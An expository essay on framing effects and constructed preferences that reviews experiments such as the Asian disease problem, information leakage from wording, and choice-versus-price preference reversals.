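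These limits don't apply if people's answers vary at random. If every student had a 72% chance of taking the sure option when reading about lives saved and a 22% chance when reading about deaths, the group results would look the same as in 1981. If the students could answer both versions without their first answer affecting their second, 56% would by chance make the classic switch from the sure option to the gamble (0.72 × 0.78), 6% would make the opposite switch (0.28 × 0.22), and 38% would give the same answer twice. But no student would reliably reverse, and in another round a different group would make the classic switch.

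Whether or not each person would always answer the same wording the same way, the change in wording must shift people's chance of taking the sure option by 50 percentage points on average. Half of them could be reversing their choice, in which case the other half may have settled preferences. Or everyone's chance could be shifting by 50 points, in which case it's hard to say that any of them has a settled preference, unless much of the variation is carelessness.

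A fairly large gap can also come from a small change in everyone. If people have stable leanings of different strengths, and talk of deaths moves them all slightly towards the gamble, only those who were close to undecided will switch. Tversky and Kahneman made participants choose one programme or the other, so people with hardly any preference counted as much as people with a strong one. On this explanation, the switchers had little or no preference to begin with, and the experiment gives no reason to doubt anyone else's preferences.

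### When the same people answer both versions

Asking each person both questions seems the obvious way to find out how many reverse. In the experiment that McKenzie and colleagues report, 71% of participants took the sure option in the lives-saved version and 55% in the deaths version. If two separate groups had given these answers, the share who would switch from the sure option to the gamble could have been anywhere from 16% to 45%. The actual figure was about 20%, close to the minimum. If that figure counts only switches in this direction, about 4% must have switched the other way, because the gap between the versions was 16 points.

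The participants' answers were clearly more stable than independent random draws. If everyone had answered the two versions independently, with a 71% chance of taking the sure option in one and a 55% chance in the other, 32% would have made the classic switch and 16% the opposite one. Most participants must have carried something over from one question to the next, perhaps a settled preference, or perhaps the memory of their previous answer and a wish not to look foolish.

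People who see both versions may guess what the experiment is about, and Fisher cites several studies in which people who could consider both usually avoided giving different judgments. The 20% figure may therefore be too low for people who meet only one version, as they would in ordinary life. It also leaves out participants who failed the experiment's comprehension question. On the other hand, some people change their answer even when the question is identical, and a count of switchers will include them. Such random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the 16-point excess is a better measure of the wording's effect than the 20%.

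The 65% of Frisch's students who answered the two versions differently may include some who preferred the same programme both times, so the figure may overstate how many reversed. She counted any difference on her ten-point scale, including a move from a slight preference to a slightly stronger one.

It also doesn't seem possible to sort people into those who are susceptible to framing and those who aren't. Zhen and Yu (2016), in *All framing effects are not created equal*, compared the disease problem with a gambling task for rewards, which researchers had also used to measure individual susceptibility. People's results on the two measures agreed poorly. Someone who switches programmes in the disease problem may be consistent about money, which suggests that any lack of settled preferences is specific to a topic rather than a general trait of the person.

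### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

Several critics argue that readers don't understand the two versions as equivalent, even though 200 saved and 400 dead add up to 600. Kühberger pointed out in 1995 that the sure option, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both of its possible results. When he added that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. When he described the sure option only by what would not happen ("400 people will not be saved" in one version and "200 people will not die" in the other), the effect reversed.

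Mandel (2014) proposed that readers take the numbers as minimums. If someone reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and guesses that about 250 will be saved, the sure option is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If the same person reads "400 people will die" as "at least 400" and guesses 450, they expect the sure option to save only 150, so the gamble is better. Anyone who reads the numbers this way and wants to save as many lives as possible should switch from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changes, even though their preference for saving lives is settled.

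To test this, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the numbers in some versions. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *"Exactly"*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version, where Mandel had about 38. They also cite results from a colleague, Uri Simonsohn, who uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in his classes.

| Experiment | Sure option, lives saved | Sure option, deaths | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
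| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" (250 students) | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

The framing gap in Mandel's experiment halved, but the sample was so small that the reduction could easily have been chance (p = 0.293). A 16-point gap between groups of 38 is compatible with a true gap of nearly 40 points or with no gap. In their larger experiment, Simmons and Nelson found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the wording (p < 0.001).

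Other researchers found similar results with different methods. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) trained participants to fill in whatever an incomplete description left out, so that they took "200 will be saved" to mean that the other 400 would not be. The participants still showed framing effects. Walch, testing in German, found both risky-choice and attribute framing effects with the equivalent of "exactly". With the equivalent of "at most", the risky-choice effect reversed. This is sensible, because "at most 200 will be saved" means the sure option may save fewer than 200, while "at most 400 will die" means fewer than 400 may die.

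So people do respond to minimums and maximums when they think a speaker means them. In another of Mandel's experiments, the standard effect appeared among participants who had read the numbers as "at least" but not among those who had read them as exact. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to a reading, and those who took the numbers as exact may have been more careful. Mandel's explanation probably accounts for some people's choices, but it can't account for the whole effect, because adding "exactly" would then have removed it.

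The linguist Geurts (2011) objects that the sentences differ in meaning even if the numbers are exact. Swapping two phrases that mean the same thing shouldn't change what a sentence says. Yet "It's good that 200 people will be saved" is a natural remark, while "It's good that 400 people will die" is monstrous. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this difference affects whether a choice is rational, unless the two sentences also give the reader different information.

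Their doubt seems right. To call something good is to compare it with an alternative. One sentence suggests that the alternative is fewer people being saved, and the other that it is fewer people dying. This is very close to Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, in which the wording sets the point from which people measure gains and losses. Geurts shows that the sentences aren't synonyms, but description invariance requires only that they describe the same outcome and that the chooser understands this.

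### How much of the effect survives

Adding "exactly" answers Mandel's objection but not Kühberger's, because "exactly 200 people will be saved" still mentions only the survivors. DeKay tested both objections at once with 1,697 American adults, who each answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay varied whether the descriptions of the sure option and the gamble included only the good part of the result, only the bad part or both. A full description of the sure option would be either that 200 people are saved and 400 are not saved, or that 200 people do not die and 400 die.

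| What the descriptions mention | Chose the gamble, gains | Chose the gamble, losses | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard problem | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Gains: good part of sure option, bad part of gamble. Losses: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |
| Gains: bad part of sure option, good part of gamble. Losses: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

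The omissions in the descriptions mattered more than whether the wording was about gains or losses. DeKay could triple the framing effect or reverse it by choosing which half of each option to mention. Kühberger was therefore right that much of the effect in the standard problem comes from describing only half of the sure option. When both options were described in full, about two-fifths of the standard effect remained.

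Most earlier studies had found no effect with full descriptions. DeKay notes that they typically had fewer than 100 participants in those conditions, and that many took place in other countries. His comparison of full descriptions involved 477 people and replicated his 2024 experiment with Dou. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four topics. The effect may not hold everywhere, but there is now better evidence that it persists with full descriptions than that they remove it.

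DeKay also offers an explanation for the framing effect that remains when options are fully described. In his model, people favour whichever option has the more positive description, and a description that mentions both the good and the bad part falls in between. On that assumption alone, fully described options would produce no framing effect. The model predicted the results better when he also assumed that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "400 people will die", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "200 people will be saved". The best fit gave these negative phrasings 61% of the adjustable weight in the model, which implies that full descriptions should leave 39% of the standard effect. He added this version of the model after planning the study, but it also fitted the data from 2024.

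If this is correct, the people who still switch know how many would live and how many would die, but respond to the tone of "not saved" or "die". The argument against settled preferences depends on this kind of reversal, but it involves far fewer people than the 1981 figures suggest. With full descriptions, 75.0% took the sure option in the gains version and 34.9% gambled in the losses version. If each person's answer to each version is fixed, between 10% and 35% would switch from the sure option in the gains version to the gamble in the losses version.

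## Does a speaker's choice of words carry information?

Someone who reads that 85% of patients survive a treatment can work out that 15% die. They also know that the writer chose to mention the survivors. In *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003), the psychologists McKenzie and Nelson argued that this choice is often informative, because people don't pick between equivalent descriptions at random. If doctors tend to mention survivors when a treatment does better than the alternatives, a patient who hears about survivors has some reason to think this one does, and can reasonably rate it more highly than a patient who hears about deaths would.

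Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, developed this into a general defence of people who show framing effects. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if they are always true or false together. A listener may still be able to infer something relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one instead of the other. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage, and descriptions are information equivalent only if there is none. They argue that a framing effect is a sign of irrationality only when the descriptions are information equivalent.

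Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* (2008) that logically equivalent descriptions don't give participants in an experiment equivalent information. They accept that anyone who knows that 85% survive also knows that 15% die, and that whatever follows from one of these facts follows from the other. But participants know the survival rate only because somebody has told them, and "the doctor said that 85% survive" is not equivalent to "the doctor said that 15% die", because one can be true when the other is false.

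Anyone can check whether two descriptions are logically equivalent by reading them, but researchers have to study how people talk to find out whether the descriptions are information equivalent, as Sher and McKenzie point out in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*. The defence therefore depends on the empirical claims that speakers' wording varies with something relevant to the listener's choice and that listeners pick this up.

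### How wording can be evidence

Here is an invented example. A new treatment is as likely as not to beat the norm, meaning the survival rate of the usual treatments. When a treatment beats the norm, doctors say how many patients "survive" 80% of the time and how many "die" 20% of the time. When it doesn't, they use each wording half the time. For 100 such treatments, the doctors would speak as follows:

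| | Doctor says "survive" | Doctor says "die" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment beats the norm | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Treatment doesn't beat the norm | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Doctors say "survive" about 65 treatments, and 40 of those beat the norm. A patient who hears "survive" should raise her probability that the treatment beats the norm from 0.5 to about 0.62 (40 ÷ 65). If she hears "die", she should lower it to about 0.29 (10 ÷ 35). The two sentences give the same survival rate, but they justify different probabilities that the treatment beats the norm.

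This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Sher and McKenzie show that the result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If speakers are more likely to use one wording when some condition holds than when it doesn't, a listener who is unsure about the condition should think it more probable after hearing that wording than after hearing the alternative. Fisher, who uses information leakage in her account of description invariance, thinks it more plausible that listeners treat the wording as making the condition more probable than as making it certain.

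In the example, doctors say "survive" in 65% of cases and "die" in 35%. Hearing "survive" raises the patient's estimate by 0.115, while hearing "die" lowers it by 0.214. She learns less from "survive" because she expects it more. The two changes must balance when weighted by how often each word is used, because a patient who could predict that her estimate would rise on average ought to have raised it already. Multiplying each change by its frequency gives about 0.075 for both words. When a speaker has only two possible wordings, the rarer one therefore always moves the listener further.

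The patient learns nothing from the wording if she already knows the norm. If she knows that 70% of patients survive five years with the usual treatments, she can see that 85% is better. She also learns nothing if the doctor tosses a coin to choose the wording, because "survive" would then be equally likely for good and bad treatments, and her estimate would stay at 0.5. The same is true if the wording comes from a hospital whose leaflets always report survivors, or from a sales representative who would say "survive" however poor the treatment was.

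### What speakers reveal

McKenzie and Nelson asked people to describe a cup with water at the halfway mark. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had been empty. The earlier level is a reference point, with which the speaker compares the present level. Speakers were also more likely to describe a medical treatment by its mortality rate when that rate was above the reference point than when it was below.

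A reference point can also be an expectation. In an experiment from a 2006 paper, Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a six-sided die six times and report the result. Some participants had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had a die with five white sides and one black side. The dice were secretly weighted, so the results often differed from what the colours suggested. When the die came up black three times and white three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported how often it came up black, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. Black had come up more often than the first group would expect from their die, and less often than the second group would expect from theirs.

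These figures imply that the speaker's choice of words is a fairly strong signal of which die the speaker had. Consider a listener who knows that the result was three of each and thinks the speaker was equally likely to have either die. That listener should put the probability of the mostly white die at about 0.70 (83 ÷ 119) after a report about black, and at about 0.21 (17 ÷ 81) after a report about white.

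Speakers' choice of words also seems to reveal their attitudes. Duchon and colleagues (1989) found that participants gave a research team a bigger budget when they read that 30 of its last 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 of the 50 had failed. Sher and McKenzie reversed this experiment by having participants describe the team. Half of them read about leading researchers who took on very difficult projects, had revolutionary successes and failed valiantly. The other half read about an utterly incompetent team with the same numbers of successes and failures. Participants then completed a description of the team for a supervisor, stating its record as either successes or failures. They were much more likely to mention successes if they had read about the impressive team.

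This experiment gave participants no clear reference point, since a brilliant team working on very hard problems might be expected to succeed more or less often than average. Sher and McKenzie think speakers mention whatever stands out to them, and that a feature can stand out for reasons other than being above a reference point. They suggest that people would be more likely to describe a football team by its wins if the wins were dramatic and the losses dull. On this view, a positive description is an implicit recommendation. The idea is vaguer than the claim about reference points, because Sher and McKenzie have no general theory of what stands out to a speaker.

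Speakers also choose words for reasons that have little to do with quality. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, distinguish a tendency to mention whichever part has increased from a tendency to mention whichever part is larger. A doctor may say that 85% survive just because 85 is more than 15. This makes "85% survive" a weaker signal of quality. It probably makes "15% die" a stronger one, since a doctor who says that has mentioned the smaller group despite this tendency.

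### What listeners take up

Speakers' habits can explain framing effects only if listeners respond to them. McKenzie and Nelson therefore told other participants that the amount of water in a glass had changed and that someone then described the glass as "half full" or "half empty". They asked whether the glass had been full or empty before. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants were more likely to infer that it had been full when they read "half empty" than when they read "half full". The same was true for "1/4 empty" compared with "3/4 full", and for "3/4 empty" compared with "1/4 full". In a medical version, participants were more likely to infer that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that 50% of patients survived the new one than when they read that 50% died.

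Listeners also treated the rarer wording as stronger evidence. People usually describe a container by how full it is, so "half-empty" is the less common description. As a group, participants were more confident that a "half-empty" glass had been full than that a "half-full" glass had been empty, as Bayes' theorem predicts.

A critic could object that the question itself prompted these inferences, since someone asked about a glass's earlier state has little to go on except the wording. Sher and McKenzie addressed this by giving each participant two clear plastic cups, one full of water and one empty. As if it were only a preliminary step, the experimenter asked them to pour water from one cup into the other and then set aside either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". After pouring, both cups were half full, so either fit the request. Participants chose the cup that had been full more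 often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. The pattern also held when the experimenter asked for cups that were a quarter or three-quarters full or empty. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not guessed the purpose.

### Do these inferences cause framing effects?

The cup experiments don't rule out that people draw these inferences but rate things differently for some other reason. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested the connection between inferences and ratings, using the basketball player who "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. They divided the task among three groups.

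One group rated how valuable the player would be to a team, and showed the usual framing effect. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how often a typical player scores. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates, which implied that this player was relatively good. A third group read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, and each person also saw one estimate from the second group. They rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", even though they had all read the same description. The difference was similar to the usual framing effect.

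So the inferences are enough to produce a framing effect even when raters see the same wording. This doesn't prove that people in an ordinary experiment reach their ratings the same way. Someone who reads only "made 40%" may never think about typical players, whereas a printed figure for the typical player is hard to overlook.

People who know a lot about basketball presumably know how often players usually score, so they have less need to infer it from the wording. Leong and colleagues found that these participants showed a much smaller framing effect for the player. Participants also rated a medical treatment described by survivors or by deaths, and this framing effect was equally strong at every level of basketball knowledge, so the basketball experts weren't just harder to influence in general. However, the experimenters couldn't assign expertise at random. Someone who has watched hundreds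 of games may automatically turn "missed 60%" into "made 40%", which would also shrink the effect.

Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment on a different task that varied people's knowledge directly. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2000) asked participants to imagine a population in which everyone has genotype A or B and personality type X or Y. Some tested the hypothesis that anyone with personality Y has genotype B. Others tested the logically equivalent hypothesis that anyone with genotype A has personality X. All of them then heard about one person with A and X and another with B and Y, and said which supported the hypothesis more strongly. Most chose the person whose traits the hypothesis mentioned.

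Choosing the combination that the hypothesis mentions is sensible if the hypothesis is phrased in terms of rare traits. Finding two rare traits together is stronger evidence of a connection than finding two common ones together, because it would seldom happen by chance. Other research had found that people tend to phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events. When McKenzie and Mikkelsen told participants which traits were rare, the framing effect shrank. When the researchers used familiar conditions, such as HIV infection and psychosis, and reminded participants which were rare, the effect almost disappeared, and participants chose the rare combination whether or not the hypothesis mentioned it.

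If framing effects come from inference, people who are good at inferring what a speaker implies should show them more strongly. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*. They gave 597 American adults a report on a study that found no difference between girls and boys in mathematics. Some read that girls do just as well as boys, and others that boys do just as well as girls. The group that comes last in these sentences sounds like the standard. Participants then said which group was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had influenced them most.

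| Participants | Chose boys after "girls do as well as boys" | Chose boys after "boys do as well as girls" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not cite these sentences as influential (29%) | 77% | 35% |
| Cited them as influential (71%) | 51% | 29% |

The difference can't come from reading "as well as" to mean "at least as well as", because that would favour the group named first. In a separate test, participants inferred journalists' beliefs from how they compared two fictional peoples, and predicted which wording journalists with given beliefs would choose. Participants who had chosen the group that the report treated as the standard averaged 80% correct, while those who had chosen the other group averaged 70%. The gap was modest, but it remained when Holmes and colleagues controlled for reflective thinking and the ability to read other people's emotions. This result is hard to reconcile with the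 idea that framing effects come mainly from careless reading.

In a second experiment by Holmes and colleagues, participants who cited the sentences were less affected only when the sentences touched on a stereotype, which suggests that they noticed the implication and rejected it. A listener can therefore understand what a wording implies without accepting it.

### When people know the wording is random

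The older explanation of attribute framing is that "lean" brings pleasant things to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones, and that these associations affect people's ratings. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) reports evidence that attention also contributes, but does not rule out associations. Both could operate alongside inference from the speaker's choice of words. But if the speaker had no choice, that inference should stop, while the associations should still affect ratings.

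In most framing experiments, the experimenters assigned the wordings at random, so a participant who read "missed 60%" had no better reason to think badly of the player than one who read "made 40%". McKenzie and colleagues accept that random assignment makes the wordings uninformative. But participants don't know about the random assignment, so it's reasonable for them to read a sentence as though somebody had chosen its wording in the ordinary way.

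McKenzie and colleagues compare this to a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard, in which two tabletops of identical shape seem to have different proportions. Viewers misjudge the drawing because they use depth cues that would be reliable if the tables were real. Similarly, someone who responds to a randomly chosen wording may be relying on a habit that works well in conversation.

Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, asked 439 students at the University of California San Diego to rate the basketball player while imagining that they were recruiting for a team. Some read that a fellow recruiter had decided how to phrase the player's record, and others that a computer had decided at random. Both groups gave higher ratings when the record was phrased with "made", and the effect was not significantly smaller in the computer group.

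In two more of Leong's experiments, a friend describes a package of ground beef as "85% lean" or "15% fat". In one, with 436 students, some participants were told that a tear in the label had removed the other description, so the friend could only read out what was left. The friend's wording should then have counted for less than when the label was intact. In the other, with 381 students, some participants imagined that the friend had used the description missing from the label. The friend would have had to work out that figure, presumably for a reason, so the wording should have counted for more. The framing effect was about the same in every condition.

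These results are awkward for the defence because they are what one would expect if "made" and "lean" just sound better than "missed" and "fat". Leong replies that listeners draw the inference quickly and mostly unconsciously, so what they know about how the words were chosen doesn't affect it. Sher and McKenzie had suggested a comparison with faces in 2006, in which Sue may still look happy to Bob even if he knows that a nervous disorder makes the corners of her mouth turn up.

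This reply is plausible, but it changes the defence. A patient who doesn't know why her doctor mentioned survivors may be reasoning well. But a participant who knows that a computer picked the words and still rates the player more highly is not responding rationally to evidence in that case, even if the habit behind the rating is useful.

Leong then looked for a setting in which listeners would stop relying on the wording. Seventy-three pairs of students played a game in which the speaker saw two partly filled cups, a target and a hidden one. The speaker sent one of two messages, describing the target either by how full it was or by how empty it was. The listener saw only the message and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the hidden cup. For the first 16 rounds, both players earned a point when the listener was right. For the next 16, the speaker earned a point only when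 the listener was wrong.

| | Interests aligned | Interests opposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker said "full" when the target was fuller | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker said "full" when the target was emptier | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Listener guessed correctly | 77.6% | 54.3% |

When speakers' and listeners' interests conflicted, speakers stopped revealing which cup was fuller and listeners stopped relying on the wording. Leong cites a similar result from Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2020), in which participants accepted a default option set by another player 90% of the time when the two players' interests were aligned and 58% when they weren't.

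The cup game is weaker evidence about ordinary framing than it first appears. Listeners guessed at a fact for points over many rounds, with feedback after each, rather than rating anything. Some may also have simply matched "full" with "fuller". When Leong ran the cooperative version with another 49 pairs and asked whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target, the pairs used the expected code in 40% of rounds and its opposite in another 40%. People can evidently disregard a speaker's wording when they have a reason to distrust it, but the game doesn't show that their ratings of beef or basketball players would change too.

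Sher and McKenzie claim only that informative wording justifies the direction of the usual framing effect. Whether people change their ratings by the right amount depends on how often real speakers use each wording and on how much a comparison with the norm should matter. A patient who hears how many people survived a treatment could be right to think a little better of it but still raise her opinion too much.

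### Risky choices

The defence doesn't extend easily to the Asian disease problem. To justify people's choices there, researchers would have to find a condition under which speakers are more likely to talk about lives saved, and show that it gives listeners a reason to take the sure option. McKenzie and colleagues concede that, as far as they know, nobody has done this. The standard problem also uses the same kind of wording for both programmes, so if talk of lives saved is a recommendation, it applies to both and gives a listener no reason to prefer the sure one.

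In one of two preliminary experiments that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants read a full description of each programme, including how many people would live and how many would die, and then had to persuade a listener to choose a particular one. They could describe both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. They were more likely to pick "saved" when arguing for the sure option than when arguing for the gamble. Sher and McKenzie caution that participants may have deliberately imagined how a listener would react, which speakers might not do in ordinary conversation.

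In the other, more natural experiment, participants said which programme they preferred and then described both to a committee, choosing the wording for each separately. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thought the speaker was equally likely to prefer either programme, hearing the sure option described with "saved" should raise the probability that the speaker preferred it to about 0.63, and hearing it described with "die" should lower that probability to about 0.27. These figures are close to those in the invented medical example.

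But most participants, whichever option they preferred, described the gamble as a one-third chance that 600 people would be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 would die. They seldom used the matched wordings of the standard problem, so the experiment doesn't show what a listener could infer from those wordings.

A patient who infers that a treatment beats the norm learns about the treatment, whereas a committee member who infers that an official prefers the sure option learns about the official, since the consequences of both programmes have already been stated. It might be sensible to defer to a trusted official, but the students in 1981 had no obvious reason to think that whoever wrote the questionnaire knew better than they did how to weigh saving 200 lives for certain against a chance of saving 600. The defence also does not yet account for the reversals that remained when DeKay described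 both programmes in full.

### Fixed values, different beliefs

When information leakage explains a framing effect, the effect is no evidence that the person lacks settled preferences. Suppose the patient in the invented example would rate a treatment 8 out of 10 if she knew it beat the norm and 4 if she knew it didn't, and that no choice of words could change these ratings. After hearing "survive", she thinks there is a 0.62 chance that it beats the norm, so she rates it about 6.5. After hearing "die", she rates it about 5.1. Her ratings differ because the wording changed her beliefs about the facts, not her values.

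The patient is a counterexample to the claim that someone with a determinate preference will choose the same option under any two logically equivalent descriptions. A defender of the argument can restrict the claim to information-equivalent descriptions, but then needs evidence that people's choices change between those descriptions, which an ordinary attribute-framing experiment doesn't provide. The wording also changes what the patient believes about the treatment, but this needn't mean that her belief was unsettled. She initially gave the treatment an even chance of beating the norm, and revised that estimate when the wording gave her evidence.

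*On glasses half full or half empty*, a philosophical analysis of the debate, proposes that the controversy is first about interpretation and only then about rationality. For the question of whether people have settled preferences, how they interpret the words may matter more than whether they reason well. A recruiter might know that a computer picked the wording and still be unable to help supposing that a player who "made 40%" of his shots is better than average. The recruiter would be making a mistake about basketball, but might still have a settled view of how much a better-than-average player is worth.

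If "made" merely sounds better to the recruiter, he would estimate the same scoring rate for a typical player under either wording, and no difference in belief would explain why he values this player more under one of them. Leong's experiment with the computer can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants rated the player's value but didn't estimate how often a typical player scores. Researchers could ask people who know the wording is random for that estimate, to see whether they still draw the inference.

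## Are preferences constructed when people are asked?

What people infer from a speaker's wording can explain some framing effects, but a more general explanation is that people construct their preferences while answering. Slovic argues that they do this, rather than read their preferences off a "master list", when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments. They may start from a number in front of them and adjust it, go by the most important feature alone, or look for a reason that would justify choosing one option.

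In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* ("labile" means easily changed), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) start from the fact that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. People therefore have to derive specific preferences from more basic values, and they look for cues in a world that may be indifferent, helpful or manipulative. On this account, people have basic values before they are asked a question, but those values may not be enough to determine their answer.

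Tversky and Thaler used a joke about three umpires to illustrate three views of what a value is. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On the corresponding view, values are like body temperature, and people report them as best they can, perhaps with some error. The second umpire says he calls pitches as they are. On this view, people know their values as they know the multiplication table, so conflicting answers should be rare slips. The third umpire says pitches are nothing until he calls them. On this view, people commonly make their values in the course of answering. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted this last view best.

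"Constructed" can mean three things. The weak claim is that people compute their answers on the spot from stable values, much as they might work out the product of 17 and 24, which has a fixed answer that few people have memorised. The woman who cared mainly about her commute was in this position when the agent described two flats to her. The middle claim is that a person's values rule out some answers but leave a range, and that which answer they give within it depends on cues such as a suggested price. She might be sure that a bottle of wine is worth more than $5 and less than $30 to her, though there is no fact about whether it is worth $12 or $20. The strong claim is that people have no stable values behind their answers. The psychologist Nick Chater defends a version of this in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people improvise their beliefs and desires from moment to moment rather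 than reporting them from a hidden store.

Only the middle and strong claims count against determinate preferences. The weak claim is compatible even with inconsistent answers, because people can make mistakes when computing them.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Much of the evidence that preferences are constructed comes from experiments that change how people give their answers but not how the options are described. These experiments test procedure invariance, the rule that different ways of asking for a preference, such as having people choose between options or price them, should give the same ranking. Similarly, the heavier of two parcels should be the same whether they are weighed on a pan balance or a sliding scale.

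Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein showed in 1971 that choosing and pricing can disagree. They then repeated the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-chance bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips | Gain of 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips | Gain of 9 chips |

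Each chip was worth 25 cents. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play, and later stated the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the high-chance bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. So people's choices barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

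Suppose a gambler chooses the high-chance bet over the long shot, but prices the high-chance bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. If she means these prices, the high-chance bet is exactly as good to her as 8 chips, and the long shot is exactly as good as 12. She would rather have 12 chips than 8, so she should prefer the long shot. An experimenter could exploit this. The gambler starts with the long shot and willingly swaps it for the high-chance bet. She sells that for 8 chips, then pays 12 to get the long shot back. She now has the bet she started with and 4 fewer chips. Some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants persisted in this pattern, and could have kept losing money without ever playing a bet.

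Economists tried hard to eliminate these preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) listed thirteen reasons why the result might not matter to economics, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They paid participants for their decisions, allowed them to say that they were indifferent, checked whether participants were bargaining, and had economists run the study. The reversals persisted, and other economists still found many after raising the stakes or putting the money on a desk in front of participants.

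Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) worked out where the inconsistency comes from. They had people choose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between their prices for the two bets, such as 10 chips for the gambler above. If she takes the 10 chips over the long shot, she overpriced it at 12. If she prefers the long shot to 10 chips and 10 chips to the high-chance bet, her choices are circular, because she had already chosen the high-chance bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. In the other 90%, people's prices conflicted with their choices, and overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

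Slovic attributes these reversals to people giving more weight to whatever resembles the answer they have to give. Someone who has to name a price starts from the prize, which is also a sum of money, and adjusts downwards too little for the poor odds. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occurred with sums of money that carried no risk. When participants chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

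In another problem, respondents compared two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Researchers inferred from this number which programme each person would have chosen given the original figure. Only 4% of these inferred choices favoured the programme that saved more lives.

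### What reversals add to framing effects

The casino study avoids one possible objection to the Asian disease problem, that the two descriptions mean different things to readers. Each gambler saw the same bets with the same odds, and only the form of the answer changed. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues point out that procedures, like wordings, can convey information. This is plausible when people have to guess a product's quality, but it's hard to see what a gambler could learn about a bet from being asked for a selling price when she already knows the odds and prizes.

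Reversals rule out the idea that people accurately consult one stored ranking for both choosing and pricing, but they are consistent with the weak claim. Pricing a gamble is difficult, and people who start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds will overprice long shots even if their values are settled.

The road safety problem is harder to explain as a slip. To fill in the missing figure, respondents had to decide how much money a saved life was worth, and their answers implied a different choice from the one most people made when asked to choose directly. Perhaps they had no settled rate of exchange between money and lives, so they chose by the number of lives saved but tried to balance lives against money when naming a figure. That would support the middle claim but not the strong one, because people can lack an exact rate of exchange and still firmly prefer saving more lives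 to saving fewer at the same cost.

### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether a meaningless number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 MIT business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number ($34 for a number ending in 34), then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

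| Product | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The number was significantly related to the students' price for every product, even though each fifth had only about 11 students. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered. Yet the students' prices made sense relative to each other. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

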